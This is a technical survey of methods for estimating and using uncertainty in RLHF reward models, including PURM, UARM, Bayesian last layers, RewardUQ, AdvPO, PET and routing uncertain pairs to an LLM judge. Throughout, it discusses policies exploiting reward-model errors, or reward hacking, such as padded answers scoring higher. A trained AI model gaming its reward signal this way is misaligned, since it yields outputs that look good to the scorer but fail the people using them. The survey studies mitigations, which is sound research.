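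The guarantee requires only that the new answer comes from the same source as the held-out ones. Its count is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th. This holds even if the network's quantiles are bad, though the intervals may then be very wide.

But the 90% is an average over all answers. Suppose 5% of the held-out answers are unusual, and the intervals contain the true rating for half of these and for 92% of the rest. The average is still about 90%. If training then moves the policy until 80% of its answers are unusual, coverage falls to about 58%. Pan and colleagues warn that such a severe shift could make the intervals less reliable. They also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual answer as the data grow, but only if the quantiles become accurate and each answer's ratings have a single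 peak, which would not hold if annotators split into two opposed camps.

Pan and colleagues tested whether predictions with narrow intervals are accurate. They used each method to predict ratings for a test set, then selected the half of its predictions with the least uncertainty. The table shows the mean squared error on that half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
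| No uncertainty, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best other method | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three data sets, although its lead on HelpSteer was small. The methods made different predictions, so a lower error could come from better predictions as well as from a better choice of answers. The test answers came from the original data sets, so the experiment doesn't show how the intervals behave after a policy changes.

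UARM uses the median as its score. If five annotators rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, the median is 4, so the score doesn't reflect the two zeros, much as with training on majority labels. The interval is then the only sign that the annotators disagreed.

### Learning a spread from choices

Most preference data consist of choices, not ratings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to learn a spread from these. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and predicts

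P(A preferred to B) = E[σ(D)], where D is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B²

An ideal learner uses this same average when it is unsure of the true score gap. PURM estimates the average from random draws of D.

The table shows how the spread affects the loss for one vote when A's mean is 2 higher than B's. The third column uses the formula above, with the standard deviation of D set to 3.

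| Vote | No spread | Spread of 3, formula | Spread of 3, printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| For B | 2.13 | 1.27 | 2.62 |

Under the formula, a wide spread raises the training loss when the model has ranked the pair correctly and lowers it when the ranking is wrong. Sun, Cheng and colleagues argue that PURM therefore learns to assign wider spreads to the answers it tends to misjudge.

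The code printed in their appendix averages the losses of the random draws, whereas the formula averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. With the code's method, a wide spread raises the loss for both votes, as the last column shows. This is true for any pair because −log σ is convex, so training would always push the spread toward zero. The printed code is abbreviated and the experiments may have used another version, but the difference matters to anyone who copies it.

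PURM doesn't use s directly as its measure of uncertainty. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

√( 2·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distant ones. An answer's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other answers. Sun, Cheng and colleagues chose this measure because a standard deviation of 10 is large if other answers' scores differ by 1, but negligible if they differ by 10,000.

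A drawback of this measure is that it treats an answer with an extreme score as certain. Suppose every answer has a standard deviation of 1, and all answers except a new one have a mean of 0. The new answer's uncertainty is 1 if its mean is 0, 0.61 if its mean is 2, and 0.01 if its mean is 6. A policy that exploits the reward model's errors produces answers with unusually high means, so the measure can give those answers low uncertainty.

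In tests with an eight-billion-parameter reward model, PURM was slightly more accurate than ordinary Bradley-Terry training in all four parts of RewardBench, and about as accurate as an ensemble of five. As the researchers reversed more of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until about half were reversed, then fell. A good measure of disagreement should behave this way, but conflicting labels also draw the means together, which increases the overlap even if no standard deviation changes.

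On mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data unlike the training set, the average uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat. This suggests that the measure is somewhat sensitive to unfamiliar text, though the overlap also rises when a model gives similar means to all the answers in a data set.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues then trained a policy with a penalty on PURM's uncertainty. A separate reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, scored the policy's responses. The scores rose until about step 3,000, whereas with an ordinary reward model they rose until about step 1,500. Without the penalty, PURM had only a slight advantage, so most of the gain came from the overlap measure used in the penalty. As in Bai and colleagues' similar check, the two reward models may share some errors.

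### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses whole-number ratings from 1 to 9, and its model needs no new output layer. It reads the probabilities that a language model gives to the digits as the next token and rescales them to add up to one. The chance that A beats B is

Σ_s p_A(s) · Σ_{t<s} p_B(t)

which is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Training maximises this for the chosen answer. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probabilities.

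A choice between two answers doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad. The researchers therefore labelled some training answers "good", "normal" or "bad", and rewarded the model for placing probability on ratings of 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. This ties the ratings to an answer's own quality as well as to how it compares with another.

Without the quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks. GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison, averaged 71.3. Training the same language model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, which is a fairer measure of what the distribution adds.

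The quality labels mainly improved calibration. On RewardBench, the researchers grouped the ratings into the three levels and compared the predicted probabilities with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The calibration error was 26.7% for the language model before this training, 10.6% after training on choices, and 5.2% after training on both choices and quality labels. A low error means that the model's confidence in an answer's quality level is about right on average, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree about the answers with wide distributions.

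### The whole verdict of a language-model judge

A language model that judges answers by writing a rating also assigns a probability to every possible rating, but developers usually keep only the one it writes. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and gives answer B a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 2. The most probable rating (the mode) is 4 for both, but the mean is 4.45 for A and 3.1 for B.

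*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares using the mean of a model's judgment distribution with using the mode, in models that had no special training to produce distributions. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a similar result for a trained model. Replacing the weighted average with the most probable rating lowered the model's accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because many pairs tied.

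In 30 of 40 cases, the mean was more accurate when judges gave a rating immediately than when they reasoned first. A plausible explanation is that once a judge has written an argument for a rating of 4, nearly all the probability falls on 4, and the distribution no longer reflects the other arguments it might have written. Averaging over several pieces of reasoning could recover some of that information, but would take much more compute.

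The mean can improve accuracy even if the spread has no clear meaning. No one trained these judges to match the share of people who would give each rating, or to spread their probabilities more widely on unfamiliar questions. An untrained model's calibration error of 26.7% is a reason not to treat the probabilities as a measure of how much people disagree or how unfamiliar a question is.

### What one choice per pair can't determine

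Suppose 72% of annotators prefer A to B. PURM can fit this with a score gap of 0.94 and no spread, a gap of 2 and a combined spread of 3, or a gap of 6 and a combined spread of 10. The formula for an ideal learner's shrunken gap implies that all three give the same loss on this pair. The data also don't determine how the combined spread divides between the two answers.

Ordinal models have the same problem. They can fit the 72% by always giving A a 5, while B gets a 4 with probability 72% and a 6 otherwise. They can fit it equally well by always giving B a 5, while A gets a 6 with probability 72% and a 4 otherwise. Both fits predict the same votes, though opinion is divided about B in the first and about A in the second.

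Comparing A with more opponents can help. Suppose these opponents have known scores and no spread. The table compares two descriptions of A that both fit its result against an opponent with a score of 0.

| Opponent's score | A wins if its score is 0.94 with no spread | A wins if its mean is 2 and its spread is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 91% |
| 0 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 11% | 38% |

The descriptions are easy to tell apart with enough votes in each row, but A usually has only one vote. The network therefore has to combine that result with those of similar answers, and the spread it learns depends on the assumed form of the model. If annotators are less careful when two answers are far apart in quality, A's results will also look like the last column, and their carelessness will show up in PURM as a spread in A's score.

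The overall level of the spread is especially hard to learn. *RewardUQ* explains that normal noise in the rewards only smooths the logistic curve and flattens it toward 50%. If every answer had a standard deviation of 2, a model with no spread and gaps between scores half as large would make nearly the same predictions.

Ratings from several annotators avoid this problem because they show how much people differ on a single answer. But they don't solve the problem of unfamiliar answers. The loss constrains the spread, like the score, only on the training data. In the citation example, a network could give the answer with 30 citations a lead of 15 and a standard deviation of 0.2 without increasing the training loss.

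A spread head may still learn to predict a wide spread for unfamiliar answers, under the same conditions that lead an ordinary reward model to shrink their score gaps. PURM's results on foreign languages could be an example.

### Uncertainty about the weights

Bayesian methods measure the missing evidence more directly, by estimating how much the score would differ under other weights that also fit the data. The simplest version applies this only to the final layer. The score is θᵀz, where z is the network's internal state for an answer and θ is the layer's weights. Before training, the developer assumes that θ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction.

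The exact distribution of θ after training has no convenient formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, whose width depends on how sharply the loss rises around them. Its inverse covariance is

H = Σ w · (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the training pairs and I is the identity matrix. The factor w is the slope of the logistic function at the pair's score gap, which is 0.25 for an even split and smaller for a lopsided one. The standard deviation of an answer's score is then

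u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Each training pair adds to H in the direction in which its two answers differ. If the answers in many pairs differ in a feature, H is large in that direction and the feature adds little to u. If no pair has answers that differ in the feature, only λ limits the uncertainty.

This spread shrinks as votes accumulate, even if annotators keep disagreeing. Suppose the two goldfish poems differ by 1 in a feature that is the same within every other pair, and annotators split evenly between them. The spread in the estimated score gap is about 0.2 after 100 votes and about 0.02 after 10,000. A mean-and-variance head trained on individual ratings would keep a wide spread as long as the annotators disagreed.

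The method can also be too confident when a feature's value levels off. Suppose the final layer takes the number of citations as an input, and 400 training pairs have answers that differ by one citation, with each citation worth half a point. The uncertainty about a citation's value is then about 0.1, so an answer with 30 citations gets a lead of 15 over an answer with none, with a standard deviation of about 3. This uncertainty grows with distance from the data, which is an improvement on a spread head. But the calculation assumes that every citation adds the same value. If citations stop adding value after the fourth, the true lead is 2, more than four standard deviations below the estimate.

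A Bayesian method can account for uncertainty in more of the network than the final layer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, so its uncertainty estimate covers some changes in how the network represents an answer as well as in how the final layer scores it. The paper reports that using this estimate reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling.

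*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that treats the reward as an unknown random variable. At test time, the model does a Bayesian update of its distribution over the reward, using a few demonstrations in the prompt. A user could therefore show the model what they prefer without retraining it.

### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

Most researchers had tested one method at a time. *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, compares four that aim to measure model uncertainty:

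- An ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own final layer.
- Monte Carlo dropout on a model trained with DPO. Dropout switches off random parts of the model's last internal state, and the spread comes from 20 repetitions. The score comes from how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the reference model does.
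- A Bayesian final layer like the one above, but with w left out of H so that new comparisons are cheap to add.

Each method gives an answer a score and an uncertainty u, and the interval runs from the score minus a multiple of u to the score plus the same multiple. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. A confident true prediction is confident and ranks the pair correctly, while a confident false one is confident and wrong. The comparison combines the two rates into one ranking score:

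CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where CT and CF are the shares of all pairs with confident true and confident false predictions, and a is the accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy, the ranking score is 0 if it is never confident and 0.40 if it is always confident. If 60% of all pairs get confident true predictions and 6% get confident false ones, it is 0.55. The formula thus rewards useful confidence, but the weight of 0.2 is a judgement about how to trade confidence against accuracy.

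*RewardUQ* also measures calibration in two ways. One is the expected calibration error of the predicted preference probabilities. The other checks the bounds on those probabilities, adding an error when a lower bound is above the observed frequency or an upper bound is below it. Very wide bounds pass this check easily, so the comparison also needs the ranking score.

The researchers trained on three preference data sets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To save compute, they tried the adapter ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

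The size of the starting model and its earlier training mattered most. The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three data sets. Both methods keep the language model frozen, and both improved greatly when they started from a reward model. They did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout when they started from a general language model, since those two methods could adapt the model's internal states to the task.

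This fits the formula for u. A Bayesian layer, like the final layers in Banerjee and Gopalan's ensemble, can detect a lack of evidence only for features that the frozen network represents.

Larger models improved the ranking score, but with diminishing returns that the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Confident true predictions increased faster than confident false ones decreased. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors mostly below 0.10 for the probabilities and below 0.04 for their bounds. The ensemble of small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model was an exception, because its bounds became much less reliable. The smallest models gave most pairs a probability near 50% and were slightly overconfident about the rest.

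The comparison uses twice u for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout but half of u for the Bayesian layer, so the number of confident predictions depends partly on these choices. It also treats the uncertainty about two answers as separate. In the earlier example of two answers in the same unfamiliar style, the scores are 4 and 2 and the shared uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3. The Bayesian intervals, 2.5 to 5.5 and 0.5 to 3.5, overlap, so the prediction isn't counted as confident even though the gap of 2 is certain.

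RewardBench is a further concern because of known contamination, meaning that test material is in training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves it out of one of its averages for this reason. Reward models already trained on 26 million preference pairs seem the most likely to be affected, and they were also the starting points that did best. Better internal states probably explain part of their advantage, but a test on newly written pairs would show how much.

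*RewardUQ* doesn't include mean-and-variance heads, and it leaves out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates by themselves. A method can therefore rank well by being right about ordinary pairs, without being tested on whether its uncertainty rises on the answers that an optimised policy writes.

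## Using the uncertainty: penalise it, seek it, or ask someone

To train a policy, a developer who has estimated a mean score and a spread has to reduce them to a single number. Subtracting a penalty based on the spread steers the policy away from answers with uncertain scores, and adding a bonus steers it toward them. The developer can also leave the mean score unchanged and use the spread to decide which answers to show to a better judge.

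### One formula for caution and optimism

Hahami and colleagues derive both adjustments from the same starting point. They treat an answer's score r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. The cautious version imagines an opponent who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p for doing so. The answer then gets the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

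minimum over Q of  E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which moves probability toward low scores. Writing the KL divergence in terms of Q* turns the total into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The effective score is therefore −β · log E[exp(−r/β)].

The optimistic version, which has no opponent, assumes that an answer with score r succeeds with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and averages this over the possible scores. Multiplying the average by the reference model's probability of the answer gives the policy. The standard exact solution has exp(score/β) in place of this average, so the effective score is β · log E[exp(r/β)].

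If r is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of exp(±r/β) is exp(±μ/β + s²/(2β²)), and the two effective scores are

cautious: μ − s²/(2β)

optimistic: μ + s²/(2β)

### Where the ensemble rules fit

The three rules for combining an ensemble's scores follow from the cautious formula. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing the probabilities, so the effective score is the mean. When β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score and the effective score is the minimum. For a normal distribution, the formula is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

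The table applies the formula to answer A from earlier, which eight ensemble members scored 2 and two scored −1. The last column approximates the ten scores with a normal distribution that has the same mean (1.4) and variance (1.44).

| β | Exact cautious score | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.8 |

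Below β = 0.3, the approximation is lower than −1, the worst score that any member gave. The exact score can't fall below −1, because the opponent can only move probability among scores that some member gave. The approximation assumes a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every score, however low, so a small β lets the opponent move probability far into the lower tail.

The approximation also penalises surprisingly high scores. Eight members scored answer C at 0 and two scored it at 8. At β = 1, the exact cautious score is 0.22, while the variance penalty gives −3.5. If the two high scores reflect real quality that the other eight don't, the variance penalty does far more harm than the exact score does.

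Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal version as a default for small ensembles, because a distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They also suggest setting λ to 1/(2β) instead of tuning it, which seems unwise when the KL penalty is weak. Coste and colleagues combined ensembles with β = 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, yet a λ of 0.1 was enough to restrain the variance in their experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent's β and the policy's β play different roles and could have different values. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the default.

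### How caution and optimism rank two answers

In the earlier example, the conventional answer had a posterior mean of 0.91 and a variance of 0.09, and the unusual one had a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.75. The table applies the formulas at β = 1. The last column assumes the reference model gives both answers equally often.

| Score used | Conventional answer | Unusual answer | Share of unusual answer after training |
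|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.60 | 42% |
| Cautious | 0.86 | 0.23 | 35% |
| Optimistic | 0.95 | 0.98 | 51% |

The cautious score doubles the conventional answer's lead, while the optimistic score puts the unusual answer ahead. The effect of these adjustments grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the unusual answer's share is 4% under the mean, almost zero under the cautious score, and almost 100% under the optimistic score.

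If the posterior means are correct, a policy that maximises them has the highest expected quality, so the cautious score lowers average quality here. The posterior mean already discounts the unusual answer because the evidence for it is weak, and the cautious score discounts it again for the same reason. Caution can still be sensible if a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good, as with advice on drug doses.

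The penalty is more useful when the reward model hasn't shrunk its readings. The raw readings were 1.0 and 2.4, with error variances of 0.1 and 3. At β = 1, the cautious scores are 0.95 and 0.90, so the conventional answer correctly comes first. The penalty protects against exploitation of the reward model's errors, but it also strengthens the push toward safe answers. Which effect matters more depends on how much the scores have already been shrunk, which developers rarely know.

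### Penalising a whole policy instead of each answer

Penalising answers one at a time may be more cautious than necessary. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, proposes AdvPO, which instead applies the worst case to the policy's average score. AdvPO needs only one reward model and estimates uncertainty from that model's internal states for the answers in the preference data, much as a Bayesian final layer does.

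AdvPO considers every set of final-layer weights within a certain distance of the trained ones and uses the set that makes the policy look worst compared with some reference answers. This subtracts from the average score

b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

where g is the average internal state of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers, M summarises the internal states in the preference data, and b sets how far the weights may move.

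Suppose a policy writes in nine unfamiliar styles equally often, the uncertainty about each style has a standard deviation of 0.87, and these uncertainties are unrelated. Penalising each answer by its standard deviation subtracts 0.87 on average. Penalising the uncertainty about the policy's average score, as AdvPO does, subtracts only 0.87/√9, or 0.29, because the styles are unlikely to all be bad. If the policy uses a single unfamiliar style everywhere, both penalties are 0.87. In principle, AdvPO therefore penalises scattered experiments less than a habit that spreads to every answer. That would suit creative writing well, but Zhang, Ton and colleagues didn't test it.

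They trained policies from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on human comparisons, then compared the results using a combination of GPT-4 and human judgements. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, leaving out ties.

| AdvPO's opponent | Assistant dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 36% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| Penalty on each answer, same uncertainty estimate | 36% to 25% | 67% to 30% |
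| Variance penalty with three 7B reward models | 29% to 22% | 60% to 33% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 37% to 31% | 74% to 17% |

AdvPO beat every method it was compared with, but the reference answers account for much of its lead on summaries. Its lead over PPO there shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO had the same reference answers. The two methods that penalise each answer had no reference answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much AdvPO gains from being less pessimistic.

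### Teaching the reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also make a reward model pessimistic without measuring its uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a trained reward model in a loop they call PET. Each round draws several answers to a prompt, picks the highest-scoring one, and lowers its score relative to a reference answer's. The loss also includes the usual penalty for mispredicting annotators' choices, so the model can lower a score only where that fits those choices.

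In the citation example, where the data allow a lead of 15 or 2, PET would move toward 2, because an answer with a lead of 15 keeps winning and the loss directly lowers an answer's score only while it wins. PET would also lower the winning score of a good but unfamiliar answer, because it lowers any winning score that the data don't support, even if that score is correct.

On Reddit summaries, applying PET to an ordinary reward model raised the win rate of best-of-n selection against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu, Kang and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. It moved far from its starting point but still performed about as well as DPO and two related methods, or better. The accompanying theorem guarantees that best-of-n does about as well with PET as with any other reward model, but only if the preference data cover the other model's choices.

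### Changing the size of the update

Banerjee and colleagues' method leaves the score unchanged and multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score. In the two-answer example at β = 1, solving this objective numerically gives the conventional answer 85% of the outputs, compared with 58% under the ordinary penalty. Part of the increase comes from the conventional answer's small variance, which nearly removes its KL penalty.

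Besides the GPT-2 policies, the researchers trained policies from Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model. Three language models gave each text a range of likely ratings for its aesthetic value, with instructions to widen the range if people would disagree strongly. The variance here therefore represents expected disagreement among people, not missing evidence.

In all six combinations of policy and scorer, the average reward was statistically the same with and without the scaled penalty. The penalty reduced the variance across 80 training runs by a factor of 2.5 to 9, and fewer runs ended below the starting model. With Mistral and one Gemini scorer, the share of such runs fell from 36% to 7%, while with another it fell only from 48% to 41%. As expected, the benefit was smaller when the scorer's uncertainty varied less between answers, because the method relies on those differences.

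Pan and colleagues change GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. They give an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. The group average is 9, so the helpful answer gets an update of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66. Their method, UARM, estimates how much of the variance among the scores is noise and multiplies each answer's update by

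signal variance / (signal variance + that answer's noise variance)

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. The padded answer's update then falls to +0.40, but the helpful answer's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still subtracts the unweighted average, which the padded answer inflates, and divides by the standard deviation of the signal alone, which is smaller. Subtracting a weighted average would probably help the helpful answer more.

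Unlike a penalty, UARM shrinks both negative and positive updates, so training discourages unfamiliar answers less when they score low and encourages them less when they score high. The printed formula divides the full width of the interval, instead of half, by the normal quantile, which makes the noise variance four times too large if errors are normal. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings. The paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

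### What the tests of pessimism measured

The main results for AdvPO and the scaled KL penalty are rewards and win rates, with no measure of variety or creativity. Xu, Kang and colleagues also emphasise win rates and rewards, along with KL divergence. A large KL divergence doesn't imply variety. If a reference model is equally likely to tell any of 1,000 jokes and the trained policy always tells the same one, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9, the largest possible in that setting.

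The aesthetic ratings used by Banerjee and colleagues come closest to a test of creative writing, but the lower variance is between the average rewards of different training runs, so it doesn't show whether one policy's texts became more alike. These experiments support the claim that pessimism makes a policy exploit fewer of the reward model's errors, but they can't show how many good, unusual answers it eliminates.

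### Seeking uncertain answers

Uncertainty can also show where new evidence would be most useful. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) put an ensemble of small heads on a pretrained language model, and *RewardUQ* lists their work among the methods that use uncertainty to choose comparisons for training a reward model. Das and colleagues (2025) later pursued the same aim. Other researchers use uncertainty to select answers during policy training, or add a bonus for exploring uncertain ones.

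A simple bonus adds a multiple c of the standard deviation to the mean. In the two-answer example, c = 1 gives the conventional answer a score of 1.21 and the unusual one 1.47, so the unusual answer goes to the annotators. Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible set of scores at random and picks the answer with the highest score. With an ensemble, you can do this by choosing a member at random for each prompt. In the example, the unusual answer has a 37% chance of being better, so Thompson sampling would pick it 37% of the time.

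Suppose the unusual answer's true quality is 1.5, and annotators' judgements reduce its error variance from 3 to 0.3. Its posterior mean would then be about 1.15 on average, ahead of the conventional answer. If its true quality were 0, the mean would fall toward 0. In both cases the bonus would shrink, because the reward model would be less uncertain.

Seeking uncertainty works only if someone checks the answers. Adding an exploration bonus to an ordinary training run with a fixed reward model would reward the policy for finding answers the reward model can't score reliably, and nothing would correct the reward model's mistakes.

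Choosing comparisons with an estimate that mixes annotator disagreement with model uncertainty would spend part of the labelling budget on pairs like the goldfish poems, where more votes change little. Even an estimate aimed at model uncertainty may not reduce the number of labels needed. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by the spread of an ensemble's predictions worked no better than choosing them at random.

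### Discarding or down-weighting comparisons

*RewardUQ* also cites methods that drop uncertain samples during policy training. These methods don't deduct anything from an unfamiliar answer's reward, but the policy learns nothing from that answer. It therefore stays roughly as common as in the reference model, unless training on competing answers changes its probability.

Dropping comparisons from the reward model's own training data has a different effect. Developers lose little by leaving out a pair of poems if most readers disagree about which is better. But if the pair is one of the few in Faroese, removing it makes it harder for the reward model to learn to judge Faroese writing. Developers who filter training data therefore need to measure how reliable the labels are, and model uncertainty is a poor substitute for that.

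In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) weight comparisons instead of discarding them. They estimate how reliable each answer in a pair is by how typical it is for the language model that wrote it. If they can see the model's probabilities, they treat a more probable answer as more typical. Otherwise they sample several answers and check how often each appears and how much it resembles the most common one. Conformal prediction turns these measures into sets of answers, and the weight of a comparison depends on which sets its two answers belong to.

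The experiments covered every combination of three language models, three data sets and two training methods, PPO and DPO. GPT-4o rated the policies' answers for accuracy, relevance, completeness and expression on a 100-point scale. Weighting improved the average rating in all 18 combinations, by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

The method is meant to give more influence to comparisons between reliable answers. If it treats rare answers as unreliable, the reward model gets the least evidence about the answers that are already hard for it to judge. The paper is unclear about whether the method does this, because the paper calls the set with higher coverage more reliable, although that set admits less typical answers. The results don't settle the question either, because none of the four ratings measures originality.

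### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A language model that reasons before giving a verdict can often judge better than a reward model, but it takes much longer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use such a model only for the pairs where the reward model's uncertainty is highest.

Their reward model reads both answers together and predicts the score gap between them. It has eight billion parameters and learned from about 6,800 comparisons. The network first predicts a gap and then divides it by

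u = √(1 + λ · v)

where v measures how far the pair is from the training data and λ sets how much that distance matters. This has the same form as the shrinkage that an ideal learner applies to an uncertain gap. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, which chooses one answer or declares a tie.

The researchers choose pairs by u rather than by how small the gap is, because a gap near zero often means that people disagree, and a better judge can't remove that disagreement. They predict gaps directly because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a spread among separate scores can look like uncertainty when there is none.

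The table shows the results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder test in which the style of an answer can mislead the scorer. For comparison, the researchers also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Test | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, most uncertain sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
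| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge gave 86% of the accuracy gain from sending them all, and took 55% as long. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share gave 69% of the gain. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but sending uncertain pairs still improved accuracy more for the time spent. On RewardBench's chat questions, routing reached 98.3% accuracy and the judge alone reached 95.5%, so the reward model's confident choices were sometimes better than the judge's.

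The gains were smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues used routing to train a policy. They sampled four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Reward model only | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6% of pairs sent by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% |
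| 6.4% sent at random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 18.3% sent by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 17.5% sent at random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Routing by uncertainty did slightly better than random routing on both benchmarks. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, random routing at the lower rate scored slightly higher. On Arena-Hard, random calls to a better judge led to a lower score than using the reward model alone, which suggests that chance could explain differences of a point or so. Language models judged all three benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning what such judges score highly.

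The saving in judge time is clearer. If the judge handles 200 requests a minute, as in the accuracy tests, the 21,363 calls in the largest routed run take about 1.8 hours, compared with nearly ten hours for judging every pair.

When the judge picks a winner, the method sets the probability of that preference close to 1, which gives a very large gap for training. At 99%, the gap is 4.6, as large as the gap for the corrected typo. A hard case in which one answer is only slightly better can therefore produce a stronger update than an easy case in which the reward model predicts a large gap. Asking the judge several times and using its share of votes would give a more moderate gap, but would cost more.

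### A good answer that is hard to judge

Suppose again that the unusual answer's true quality is 1.5, but the reward model's posterior mean is only 0.60 for that answer and 0.91 for the conventional one. Suppose also that the reference model gives both answers equally often. The table shows how often a trained policy would give the unusual answer instead of the conventional one.

| Use of the uncertainty | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
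|---|---|---|
| Score by the mean | 42% | 4% |
| Penalise, using μ − s²/(2β) | 35% | practically none |
| Add a bonus, using μ + s²/(2β) | 51% | practically all |
| Discard the comparison | 50% | 50% |
| Label until the error variance is 0.3 | 56% | 92% |
| Ask a judge, who picks the unusual answer | 99% | practically all |
| Ask a judge, who picks the conventional answer | 1% | practically none |

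The bonus helps here because the answer is good, but it would raise the score of a bad answer with the same mean and variance just as much. Distinguishing the two requires labels or a judge's verdict.

A language model judge is faster than human labellers but less reliable. It may share the reward model's preferences, and earlier results showed that such judges often pick a winner where people are divided. An original poem could therefore lose almost every time, whereas an uncertainty penalty would only have made it less likely to be chosen. Human labels cost more, but they bring in judgements from outside the two models.

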